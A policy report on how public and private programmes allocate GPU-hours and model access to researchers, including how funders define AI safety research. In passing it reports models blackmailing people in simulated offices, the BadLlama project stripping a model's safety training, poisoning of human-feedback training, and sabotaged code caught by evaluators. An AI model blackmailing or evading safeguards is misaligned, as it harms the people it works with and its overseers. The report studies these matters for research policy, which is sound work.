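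In the same survey, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. Past winners favored the lottery more than losers did, so using one is unlikely to end complaints.

Applicants can game a lottery by entering more than once. Someone who enters five separate proposals, each with a 20% chance, has a 67% chance of winning at least once. The open access call set no limit on applications from one organisation, and UKRI's Gateway route for small awards lets a researcher submit any number of applications, provided that each stands alone. This suits large universities. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects in the first phase, an average of nearly ten each. A limit on entries would spread the awards, but a large university would then have to hold its own competition to decide who may apply.

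Applicants can also ask for more than they need. If every request has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever its size, an applicant who asks for 600,000 hours gets 200,000 on average, and one who asks for 300,000 gets 100,000. Reviewers have to hold requests down, but none of the open access call's four published criteria directly covers whether the number of hours is justified. The closest is that applicants must show their progress depends on more compute. In its *AIRR Innovator route* (2025), an earlier call for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 hours, UKRI did ask reviewers to check that the request was appropriate. A funder could also give smaller requests better odds.

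### Different rules for different sizes

Most large schemes now choose between allocation methods based on the size of the request. In Britain's Gateway route, one staff member gives each application a light review. UKRI makes awards every fortnight, using the same tiers and lottery as the larger call but giving priority to people who haven't used the national machines before. Successful applicants should have access about a month after applying. The EU reserves competitive evaluation for industrial projects of more than 50,000 GPU-hours, which can run for up to a year according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. EuroHPC JU says these requests are evaluated twice a month.

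A small award can also serve as a test for a larger one. The Innovator route expected applicants to have used a Gateway award first. Anyone who hadn't would receive only part of their hours until they showed, in the first month, that their software worked at the proposed scale. Two reviewers also assessed each proposal, but a month of real use is much harder to fake than a written case for feasibility. A small award also helps people without GPUs, who otherwise have no way to show what they could do with them. But a researcher who has to complete a three-month Gateway project and then wait for the next call may reach the main experiment half a year late.

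Boundaries between award sizes distort what applicants request. Gateway awards stop at 10,000 GPU-hours, with a possible top-up of 5,000, and the open access call started at 50,000. Each model in the *Alignment Pretraining* study took about 20,000 hours, so a safety laboratory that wanted to train one such model fell between the two. It could have inflated its request to 50,000 hours or presented parts of one experiment as separate Gateway projects. Either would have made the official records less accurate and wasted some compute or time. In Europe, a firm that needs 60,000 hours has a reason to ask for only 50,000, because it would get an answer in four days. That is less harmful and may even encourage firms to use compute more carefully.

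### Quotas during a project

An award doesn't guarantee that GPUs will be available when the recipient wants them. If every project in the open access call did all its work in the same month, the call's 8 million GPU-hours would require about 11,000 GPUs, twice as many as Isambard-AI has. UKRI therefore sets quotas on how much each project can use as it goes along. It can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

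Quotas suit a laboratory that runs small experiments every week, but not one that needs many GPUs at once. An award of 1.4 million hours spread evenly over six months would keep only about 320 GPUs busy, so a project like Olmo 3 would take all six months instead of about 56 days. The operator could let such a project save its quota for a booked slot, like a night on an observatory's telescope.

People who expect to lose unused hours may run unnecessary jobs at the end of the month. Gateway's top-up rule creates a similar incentive. A recipient can ask for 50% more hours only after using over 90% of the original award, so someone who has used 8,500 hours efficiently doesn't qualify but would after wasting another thousand. UKRI could avoid this by asking for results so far instead of a usage figure.

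### What a "free" hour costs a firm

UKRI provides its GPU-hours free, but British subsidy rules require firms to pay for part of the project. For a small firm doing industrial research, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the firm receives £70,000 of compute, the project must cost at least £100,000, and the firm must pay the other £30,000. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

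If the limit is a share *r* of total cost, a firm must spend (1 − *r*)/*r* pounds of its own money for each pound of compute it receives. The limit is lower for larger firms, and for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product and easier to finance privately. The rates below for large firms come from the Gateway route.

| Kind of project | Size of firm | Compute as a share of project cost, at most | Own spending needed for £100 of compute |
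|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | Micro or small | 70% | £43 |
| | Medium | 60% | £67 |
| | Large | 50% | £100 |
| Experimental development | Micro or small | 45% | £122 |
| | Medium | 35% | £186 |
| | Large | 25% | £300 |

With £70,000 of compute, the small firm needs £30,000 of its own if it calls the work industrial research, but about £85,600 if it calls it experimental development. Firms therefore have a strong reason to describe their work as industrial research. The line between the two categories is blurred in AI, where a company may test a new training method on the model it plans to sell.

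Unlike Canada's reimbursement, the rule does not make a firm pay part of the price of every hour. A small British firm that has already budgeted £100,000 for engineers and data on an industrial research project can receive up to £233,000 of compute. Each hour up to that limit is free, so the firm has little reason to use the hours carefully. The rule also does not guarantee any new private spending, because the firm's share may include the wages of engineers it already employs.

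Requiring applicants to contribute their own money makes frivolous requests less likely, since they have to show a real project with other costs. But it favours firms with money. At the October H100 rate, the largest open access award would be worth about $3.8 million, and a small firm would need about $1.6 million of its own to accept it. Canada's fund has the same problem.

A funder could sell the hours to the highest bidders. This would discourage waste and need no reviewers, but most of the compute would go to people who could have rented it elsewhere. The EU charges only some users. According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from the operator of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, access for industrial innovation is free for small and medium-sized firms, and larger ones can pay for what they use.

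A funder can let applicants bid for GPU-hours without favouring the rich by giving them the currency to bid with. Feeding America, an American charity, has used such a system since 2005, giving food banks an artificial currency to bid for donated food (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). A compute funder could similarly give each approved laboratory 100 points a month to spend on busy hours or the newest chips. Laboratories that could wait would save their points, so the operator could judge urgency better from their spending than from a form. But laboratories might collude, or hoard points and then all spend them at once, and the system would be too complicated for someone who only wants a few hundred hours.

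### Picking companies to back

Sovereign AI offers the national machines to a small number of firms that it considers strategically significant. It judges them on their importance to British capability, growth plans, technical quality and need for compute. The six start-ups that received its first awards work in areas such as biological models, simulated worlds and national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*.

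This method rewards companies with convincing growth prospects, which are also the most likely to attract private investors. It therefore risks crowding out private investment, as Wallsten described in American grants. The average request was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, worth over $900,000 at the October H100 rate. That is a large sum for a new company but modest for a start-up that has just raised $50 million.

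Some recipients gave the government a right of first refusal on investment. This usually lets the government match another investor's offer and take its place when the company next raises money. The public may then share in a success that its compute supported. But other investors may hesitate to spend weeks assessing a company if the government can take the deal, so accepting free compute could make it harder for a company with few offers to raise money. An agreed small shareholding would be simpler to value.

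Small firms also had to choose between Sovereign AI and the open access call, since UKRI wouldn't consider a proposal through both. This stops a firm from getting two chances at the same compute, but a firm that applies to the wrong one loses its only chance. The choice mattered because a lot of compute was at stake. Sovereign AI's applicants asked for more than eight times the GPU-hours in the whole open access call.

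### America's donated machines

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, allocates compute that it doesn't own, supplied by federal agencies and private donors. After two years it had 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

*NAIRR Program*, from the Argonne national laboratory's computing facility, lists researchers and educators at American universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies as eligible applicants. Start-ups and small businesses can also apply, but only if they have federal grants. This requirement saves some screening, because another agency has already judged the firm, but it also means that a firm with a good idea must win a federal grant before it can apply for computing time.

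Proposals to the NAIRR Pilot are at most three pages long. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least two reviewers assess each one in a roughly monthly round, and a committee with a member from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines. The committee can reduce the hours or offer a different machine. This was an important check on excessive requests in 2024, when the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit. Matching projects to machines this way favors applicants who can run on several kinds of hardware, so someone whose software works on only one type of chip may wait longer even with a better project.

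Applicants can wait months. Under the original call, applicants who submitted a request by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues were telling applicants to expect an answer within three months, plus one to three weeks to get started. A newer "Start-Up" route requires only an online form and offers one resource for up to three months, after a review of no more than two weeks. It is particularly useful for people who lack the compute to estimate how much they need.

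Donated compute costs the public little but is less dependable. In January 2026, Microsoft's and IBM's clouds were available, but those of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause". A laboratory that had prepared its software for one of the paused clouds would have had to start again on another. Donors also sit on the matching committee, which could be a problem because some applicants may be studying their products. NAIRR lets applicants hide their proposals from private partners if they request only government-funded resources, but this doesn't protect researchers who need a donor's own model.

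The public part is fairly small. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues listed had many older GPUs and 1,360 H100-generation ones, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI. These machines also serve researchers outside NAIRR. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counted over 400 teams and educators in the pilot's first 18 months. By 30 months the total was about 900, so the pace of awards had almost doubled, to roughly 40 a month.

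In September 2026 NSF announced a five-year, $35 million operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). NSF expects the centre to run a single national portal, coordinate the providers and support users. The centre can't use the money to buy or operate the machines that researchers compute on. Its $7 million a year would rent about 2.6 million H100-hours, so to do more for science than extra GPUs would, it needs to be a good deal better at matching researchers to machines and supporting them.

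The centre may also change the allocation rules. It has 12 months to propose how it will take over allocations and user support, and 24 to complete the handover. Until then, separate teams from the pilot continue to run the reviews.

### What a ballot could measure

Allocating compute by lottery lets funders compare winners with losers, as the Dutch and British voucher trials did. Few compute funders have such a good chance to find out whether their subsidy works, though Britain's cloud call came close to creating one.

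The call was for about 20 projects of up to £400,000 each, or roughly £8 million in total. Assessors would normally score applications on national benefit, impact, additionality and deliverability, then choose the best while keeping a mixture of sectors and types of firm. If there were far too many applications, they would filter them on national benefit and deliverability alone and hold a ballot among those that passed. Officials may have left additionality out of the filter because it takes time to judge, but awards to firms that don't need them do the most harm when there are many applicants.

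The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which ran the call, had not said in its guidance by 28 September 2026 whether it held the ballot. The rules for the Gateway route and the open access call also allow a draw "as required". There may have been little need for one while capacity still met demand.

If a ballot were held, evaluators could simply compare winners with losers. Suppose each winner received £400,000 of credits and used £450,000 of compute over the following year, paying for £50,000 of it themselves, while each loser bought and used £150,000. The award would have added £300,000 of compute per winner and displaced £100,000 of private spending, so each £1 of credits would have added £0.75 of compute. The evaluators would have to count every winner, even those that never used their credits, because dropping them would leave only the keener firms in the winning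 group.

Twenty winners are too few to reveal much about rarer outcomes. If half of all firms would launch a product without an award, a comparison of 20 winners with 100 losers would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Adding losers would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having so few winners. The Gateway route could allow a much more precise comparison because it makes small awards every fortnight. With 500 winners and 500 losers, the margin would be about six points.

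Evaluators have to compare people who entered the same draw. The Gateway route gives first-time users priority, so they are more likely to win than others in the same tier. If these beginners also publish less, comparing all winners with all losers would understate the benefit of compute. UKRI would need to record each applicant's tier, batch and chance of winning. It would also learn only how compute affects applicants near the funding cutoff, which means the middle tier if everyone in the top tier wins.

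The cloud call's plan to survey both successful and unsuccessful applicants is a good start, but firms can withdraw from the evaluation, and unsuccessful ones have less reason to reply. The call also puts applicants who lose the ballot on a reserve list for future rounds. Some might postpone buying compute in the hope of getting it free, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it was. The department could prevent this by telling them at once that they had no further chance, but it would be harsh to do that just to improve the evaluation. It could instead give them a date by which they would hear.

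The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises officials to plan early for a baseline and to design experiments that can detect different effects in different groups. A compute programme would therefore need to record applicants' GPU use before the draw and include enough newcomers and experienced users to measure the effect on each group.

Salmon reports that about two-fifths of the AI Research Resource's users credited it with new innovations, products or services, and that a companion study estimated a return of £6 for each £1 of public money spent on Britain's AI compute. Both figures depend on guesses or assumptions about what users would have done without their GPU-hours.

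A funder that dislikes turning good applicants away at random could randomize the size of awards instead. It might give 5,000 hours to a randomly chosen half of the successful Gateway applicants and 10,000 to the other half. After a year, the funder would know whether the extra 5,000 hours had produced anything useful.

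## How can a programme decide what counts as safety research?

A funder that wants to give GPU-hours to safety researchers must first decide who counts as one. This takes more judgement than checking an applicant's size or location, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. If a laboratory trains a coding agent to follow instructions more closely, the agent deletes fewer files by mistake, but the laboratory can also sell it for harder jobs.

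Jobs are harder to classify when they lead to a capability spillover, meaning that work funded as safety research improves what AI systems can do. Training from human feedback is probably the best-known case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

Applicants also have a reason to apply the label too broadly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways ordinary AI research gets treated as safety research. Researchers reframe it to appeal to grantmakers, companies present it as safety work to look responsible, and readers assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety. A funder's own reviewers may make that last assumption in good faith.

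### What could "safety research" mean?

The broadest definitions identify safety research by its aim. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, uses a definition that covers any endeavour "dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems". Almost anyone could qualify, since a more accurate medical model also prevents harm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes safety research by the kind of evidence it produces. Most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do, even by trying. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. A funder could ask on its application form what result would prove the applicant's safety claim wrong. Applicants who plan only to report a higher average score would struggle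 to answer.

Ren and colleagues define safety research as a set of goals that researchers can distinguish, by measurement, from improving models' general capabilities.

Many funders use a list of topics instead. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a call for proposals with separate eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each research area. A list is quick to use and helps applicants see whether their projects are eligible. But a project on "overseeing advanced AI" may mostly make a model better at mathematics, and a list can't include a topic that nobody has thought of yet.

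### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends GPUs for research on the safety of machine learning, and its staff must approve every project in advance. Its unusually explicit rule excludes work that improves general capabilities, even when safety improves as a consequence. It counts accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments among general capabilities.

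The rule therefore covers both a project's effects and how it makes models safer. If it excluded only safety gains that come from greater capability, it would admit a genuine safety method that also made models more capable. Read literally, the ban on improving capabilities is very strict, because it excludes such a method however large the safety gain.

Approved projects have no fixed limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Instead, scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and to groups that have recently used a lot of compute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. A job stops after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run. Without a quota, researchers don't have to guess how many hours they will need, but the approval decision matters more because there is no fixed cap on how much compute a wrongly approved project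 can use.

To keep their access, project leaders must report on their research each year around February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three large AI conferences. Applicants can ask for access until the next review or the one after it, and staff consider the team's previous output before granting an extension. Researchers who have a new idea between reviews need approval before working on it. Anyone who uses the cluster for unapproved work faces temporary or permanent suspension.

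The Center for AI Safety isn't accepting new applications for external access to its cluster, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster* page as of November 2026. The page lists 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. A year earlier, the Center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form was also closed but listed 256. More than 150 researchers share the 80 GPUs, which produce about 700,000 GPU-hours a year if they run nonstop, half of the largest single award in Britain's open access call. Suspension is a serious threat because a researcher who loses access may not get it back.

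The cluster has supported about 100 papers, and some of their titles suggest that staff have read the rule flexibly. WebArena is a realistic web environment for building autonomous agents, and autonomy is close to the decision-making ability that the rule excludes. SPFormer enhances an image-recognition model. Another project detects malware on Android phones, which is useful security work but has little to do with making AI safe. Titles are weak evidence, because a proposal may have included a safety question that the title leaves out. Building a test for agents also isn't the same as improving them. But someone who read only the rule would probably have expected a narrower list.

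### Three projects under the Center's rule

A proposal to build interpretability tools that trace how a model reaches an answer should pass easily. The Center says it is particularly keen to support work on transparency, and seeing how a model works doesn't in itself make the model more accurate. A developer might later use the tools to find and fix weaknesses in its training, but the applicant can't predict that, and a funder that rejected every project that might have such a use would have little left to support. If the last stage of the proposal is to use the tools to raise a model's test scores, staff could approve everything except that stage.

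A second applicant wants to improve training from human feedback, and the decision depends on what the feedback is for. A method that makes people prefer a model's answers will usually make the model more useful in general, so the rule excludes it. A study of how an attacker could corrupt the feedback is within scope, and the Center's list includes one, *Poisoning RLHF*. The list also includes *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which proposes a different way to learn from human feedback. Its title doesn't indicate a safety purpose, although a reviewer could argue that a simpler method makes a model's behaviour easier to control.

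The hardest case is a more accurate evaluator, a model that checks the work of other models. Accuracy is the Center's first example of a general capability, but an inaccurate evaluator is no use for safety. One way to decide is to compare the evaluator with a general-purpose model. Suppose the evaluator catches 70 of 100 sabotaged programs, and its previous version caught 55. If a newer general-purpose model also catches 70, the project has probably just produced a smarter model, and the rule excludes it. If a general-purpose model that is equally good at programming catches only 58, the evaluator's 12 extra catches must come from something more specific to sabotage.

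Even then, a developer could make a model more capable by using the evaluator to grade the model's answers during training. A programme that applied the rule literally would reject the project for this, but I expect most safety funders would accept it, because reliable checking is one of the main things they want. *Interpretability* and *evaluation* could appear on any funder's list of topics, so the programme has to judge the experiment itself.

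### Can a funder measure the difference?

Ren and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. These capability scores captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

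| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Overseeing answers to expert-level questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
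| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety tests in the table were barely distinguishable from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined mostly tracked capability.

The choice of metric could matter as much as the research subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a miscalibration term and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A developer could therefore get a better Brier score just by training a larger model.

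If models get better at something as they get bigger, companies will probably improve it anyway, so a subsidy for it would add little. The case for subsidy is stronger where safety stays the same or gets worse as models improve, as with sycophancy in this sample.

But these correlations describe differences between existing models, not the effect of a particular project. A team might use GPQA's science questions to study whether a weak judge can catch a stronger model's mistakes, and learn something about oversight regardless of which model scores highest. The study also left out transparency research because the field had no established tests, so it doesn't show whether interpretability has large spillovers. Its models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far behind those of 2026.

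Ren and colleagues note that researchers can control for capability by testing a safety method on one fixed model, but they doubt that this will remain the norm, because later papers tend to drop the control. A compute funder can enforce it by making it a condition of the award.

### What later studies found

Newer research has made safety scores look less reliable as a basis for funding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One measure of social bias, BBQ accuracy, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

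Even a test that is independent of capability may not measure the kind of safety its name suggests. The 2024 study couldn't reveal this problem with capability correlations alone.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. In its model, the fund can allow more spillover into capabilities when deployment of very advanced AI is far off, and less when much safety work remains. The logic is reasonable, but the fund would need a reliable way to measure the correlation.

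Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how hard it is to tell whether a test measures safety or general capability. In R-Judge, one of the tests they examined, a model must decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, scores for judging both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 when they scored just how often models recognised the safe records, though it had been 0.85 across their first nine models.

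Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. A fund using that threshold would have rejected work on recognising safe records based on results from nine models, but accepted it based on results from 20. An applicant who could choose both the metric and the models could probably find a combination that passed. A model can also do well on R-Judge's main metric without any judgement, since answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

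A funder can use correlations to ask an applicant harder questions, but I don't think it should use them as an automatic cut-off. A new method also has no results to measure until somebody has paid for the experiment.

### How well do safety experts agree?

A programme could instead ask experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how consistently safety researchers judge proposals. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field, and had four of them score each of 135 proposals written by an AI model. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

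Human researchers would match the expert labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time, and most of the other models did about as well as a coin toss.

But the 77% figure comes from fairly easy cases, and a funder also has to judge applications that its reviewers are unsure about. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. Across all judgements, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance, and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion.

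Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Misreading by one researcher accounted for 17% of it, and unfamiliarity with earlier work for 9%. The larger causes, which more careful reading won't resolve, were different expectations about how AI would behave or how well a technique would work (23%) and different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

The study measured agreement on which proposal was better, not on whether either one counted as safety research. Reviewers may agree more often on the second question, since many proposals clearly qualify or clearly don't. But for mixed projects, the answer depends on predicting where a technique will lead, and such predictions were the largest single source of disagreement in the study. A funder could easily check how often its staff agree by having two of them separately apply the rule to 50 past applications.

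### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a broader programme called the Alignment Project. It funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them act as people intend. Successful applicants get between £50,000 and £1 million in cash, and may also get cloud credits and advice. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of the credits (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

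The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The funding totals £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

The UK AI Security Institute sets the priority areas, but applicants propose their own projects. The Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. None directly addresses whether a project would make AI more capable. The Institute encourages people to apply even if they aren't sure their idea fits, and then decides whether it does. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an adviser, who doesn't sit on the panel that makes the final assessment. Working with an adviser should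 help newcomers from other fields, who may have a good idea but not know how safety researchers would describe it.

The Alignment Project agreed to fund all parts of a project that probably wouldn't fully meet the Center for AI Safety's rule. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict and steer how a model turns out. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, and the Center would have to exclude at least that part.

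AI companies pay for some of the programme. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money doesn't influence the selection process and pays for more projects that reviewers have already vetted. But the Institute's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's claim can still be true of the first round, because the company joined late. A company that joined before the next round could have more say in the selection, unless the rules changed.

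OpenAI argues for outside research on the grounds that independent teams can test ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. The Alignment Project's awards fit this description fairly well, since they include work by economists on incentives and by specialists in learning theory. But researchers who are independent of a company can still depend on a government's timetable. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to open another round that summer. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

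### Fellowships inside AI companies

Anthropic's fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, a mentor and about $15,000 of compute a month for four months. At the October 2026 H100 rate, the $60,000 total would buy about 22,000 GPU-hours, enough to train one model like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from their fellowship.

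Anthropic largely chooses the topics in its fellowship. Its researchers pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. OpenAI runs a fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 that also provides a stipend, compute and mentors. It lists priority areas such as evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset.

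Company mentors make classification easier because they know the work and see it every week, so a fellow could hardly drift from safety into general model improvement without their noticing. Mentors can also put results to use quickly. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attack after seeing only a few examples, and the company made it a key part of its safeguards.

A mentor employed by a developer has less reason than an independent funder to worry that safety research will also make models more capable, because the developer would profit from that. Mentors may also avoid proposing projects that could embarrass the company. Fellows have published unwelcome findings, including a study of 16 leading models in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail in simulated offices. Company supervision therefore doesn't rule out such work, but there is no way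 to tell from published findings how many critical projects nobody suggested.

More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. The fellowship is partly a way for the company to recruit. A charity that wanted to build up independent research would see some of those hires as a loss. A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic may also prefer a topic that the company likes.

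MATS, a non-profit fellowship, offers a compromise. Its autumn 2026 programme provided $8,000 of compute a month for ten weeks and had mentors from several companies and from independent groups. Fellows still get expert supervision, but no single developer controls all the topics.

### Exclude, split or check later?

A funder loses least from strict exclusion when it has plenty of clearly eligible applications. The Alignment Project could probably have rejected every mixed project and still found 60 good ones among its 800 applications. A funder with spare GPUs would lose more. But spare capacity is a weaker argument for accepting mixed projects than it was for relaxing checks on ordinary misuse, because a funder that fears faster AI progress may consider a capability spillover worse than leaving GPUs idle.

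The harm a subsidised project could do depends more on the ideas it produces than on the GPU-hours it uses. An extra 20,000 GPU-hours is tiny compared with what the leading developers use, but every developer can copy a published training method. A reviewer could therefore ask whether a large AI company would want to adopt the method even if it cared nothing about safety. If so, the company may fund the research without a subsidy, and the spillover into AI capabilities could be large.

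A funder can try to keep the safety benefit of a mixed project by funding only part of it. Suppose a team requests 30,000 GPU-hours, 20,000 to test whether a new training method is faster and 10,000 to test whether it makes models easier to steer. The funder could pay for only the steering test. This fails if the steering test needs the models from the speed test, because the funder then has to pay for both or neither. It also fails if the award merely frees the team's own GPUs for the speed test.

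Conditions on publication involve a trade-off, because publishing lets everyone use a safety result but spreads any capability spillover just as widely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. This would take little effort, although researchers have a reason to play down the risks of their own work.

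Some safety research is risky to publish even when it doesn't make models more capable. BadLlama, a project that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster, removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's models for a few hundred dollars, leaving it refusing fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The Center's rule on capabilities doesn't cover this danger. A funder could ask to see such results before publication to allow time for a fix. A right to block publication would go too far, particularly if the funder sells the model.

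Reviewers can assess real results during or after a project, but by then the team has used the compute and may have published the method. The Center limits this problem by reviewing projects every four months. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying before the project ends. As with Canada's reimbursements, this is hard on small teams without money to spend upfront, though the Institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

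Mixed projects are well suited to a small trial award, like the one Britain's Innovator route expected applicants to complete first. A team that wants 50,000 GPU-hours could get 2,000 to try its method on a small model, then report how the model's safety and general ability changed. If the share of flattering answers fell from 40% to 20% and accuracy stayed at 70%, the method probably improves safety in a way that greater capability would not. If accuracy also rose to 80%, the reviewers would need to check how often an ordinary model with 80% accuracy flatters its users. A small model may not behave like a large one, but the reviewers would at least have a result to discuss before committing the other 48,000 hours.

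## Who should get free, discounted or early access to AI models?

Even a team with a genuine safety project may be unable to carry it out, because a company owns the model it wants to study. The company decides whether the team can use the model, at what price, on what terms and for how long.

### How access differs from machine time

Once a model is finished, serving an extra user costs its owner only the compute they use. Suppose a company charges $1,000 for model use that costs it $400 to provide. Giving that use to a student who could never have paid costs the company $400, while giving it to a laboratory that would have bought it loses the company $1,000 of revenue. So even a selfish company has a reason to favour applicants without money. The gift to the student costs more when the company's GPUs are full, because the student's jobs then delay a paying customer's.

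A model's developer can often read users' prompts and the model's answers, which makes misuse much easier to catch than on a public computing system. But this also means that researchers looking for flaws in the model may reveal their methods to the developer before anyone else sees them.

Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anyone halfway through a study of Fable 5 had to wait more than two weeks to continue. An owner can also retire a model permanently, which stops outsiders from repeating experiments on it. Anthropic lets people apply to use some of its retired models, but charges them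 full price.

### A thousand dollars of credits

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that typically give a researcher up to $1,000 of API credits. At the prices in the *DrugTargetWorld* study, $1,000 would pay for about 240 tasks on Anthropic's Opus 5, or 3,900 on the smaller Haiku 4.5, so these credits suit a pilot study better than a large experiment.

OpenAI's credits last a year and work on any of its public models. The company is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support, but applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. That rules out some of the people with the least support, such as independent researchers. The company reviews applications once a quarter and expects to deliver credits four to six weeks later, so someone who just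 misses a review could wait over four months.

Anthropic supports only safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. It receives thousands of applications a month, reviews them monthly, and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Some of this is reasonable for such small awards. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 applications, at $50 an hour, the reading would cost as much as 25 awards. But applicants who hear nothing can't tell whether they chose the wrong topic or were unlucky. Anthropic could instead draw lots among eligible applicants and publish the odds.

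Google's Gemini Academic Program has similarly offered academics credits and higher usage limits.

OpenAI has also started a program closer to broad access. It planned to give free ChatGPT access to 10,000 academic researchers in the summer of 2026 and 100,000 through 2027, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Offers 100,000 Researchers Free ChatGPT Access*. R&D World reports that the program includes training and hands-on support. This will help scientists who want an assistant for reading papers or writing code, but a researcher who needs to ask a model the same question 5,000 times and record every answer still needs the API.

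### When text isn't enough

OpenAI lists interpretability among the topics its credits can support, and asks whether researchers can identify the concepts a model is using. But interpretability researchers can do only part of their work with credits, because an ordinary API returns text without the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

Other projects need fine-tuning, for example to test whether training a model on one narrow harmful task makes it behave badly elsewhere. Some need a version without safeguards, to measure what an attacker could do after getting past them. To find problems before the public does, evaluators need the model before its release. Anthropic's researcher programme provides none of these. The company reserves unreleased models for a small number of testing partners.

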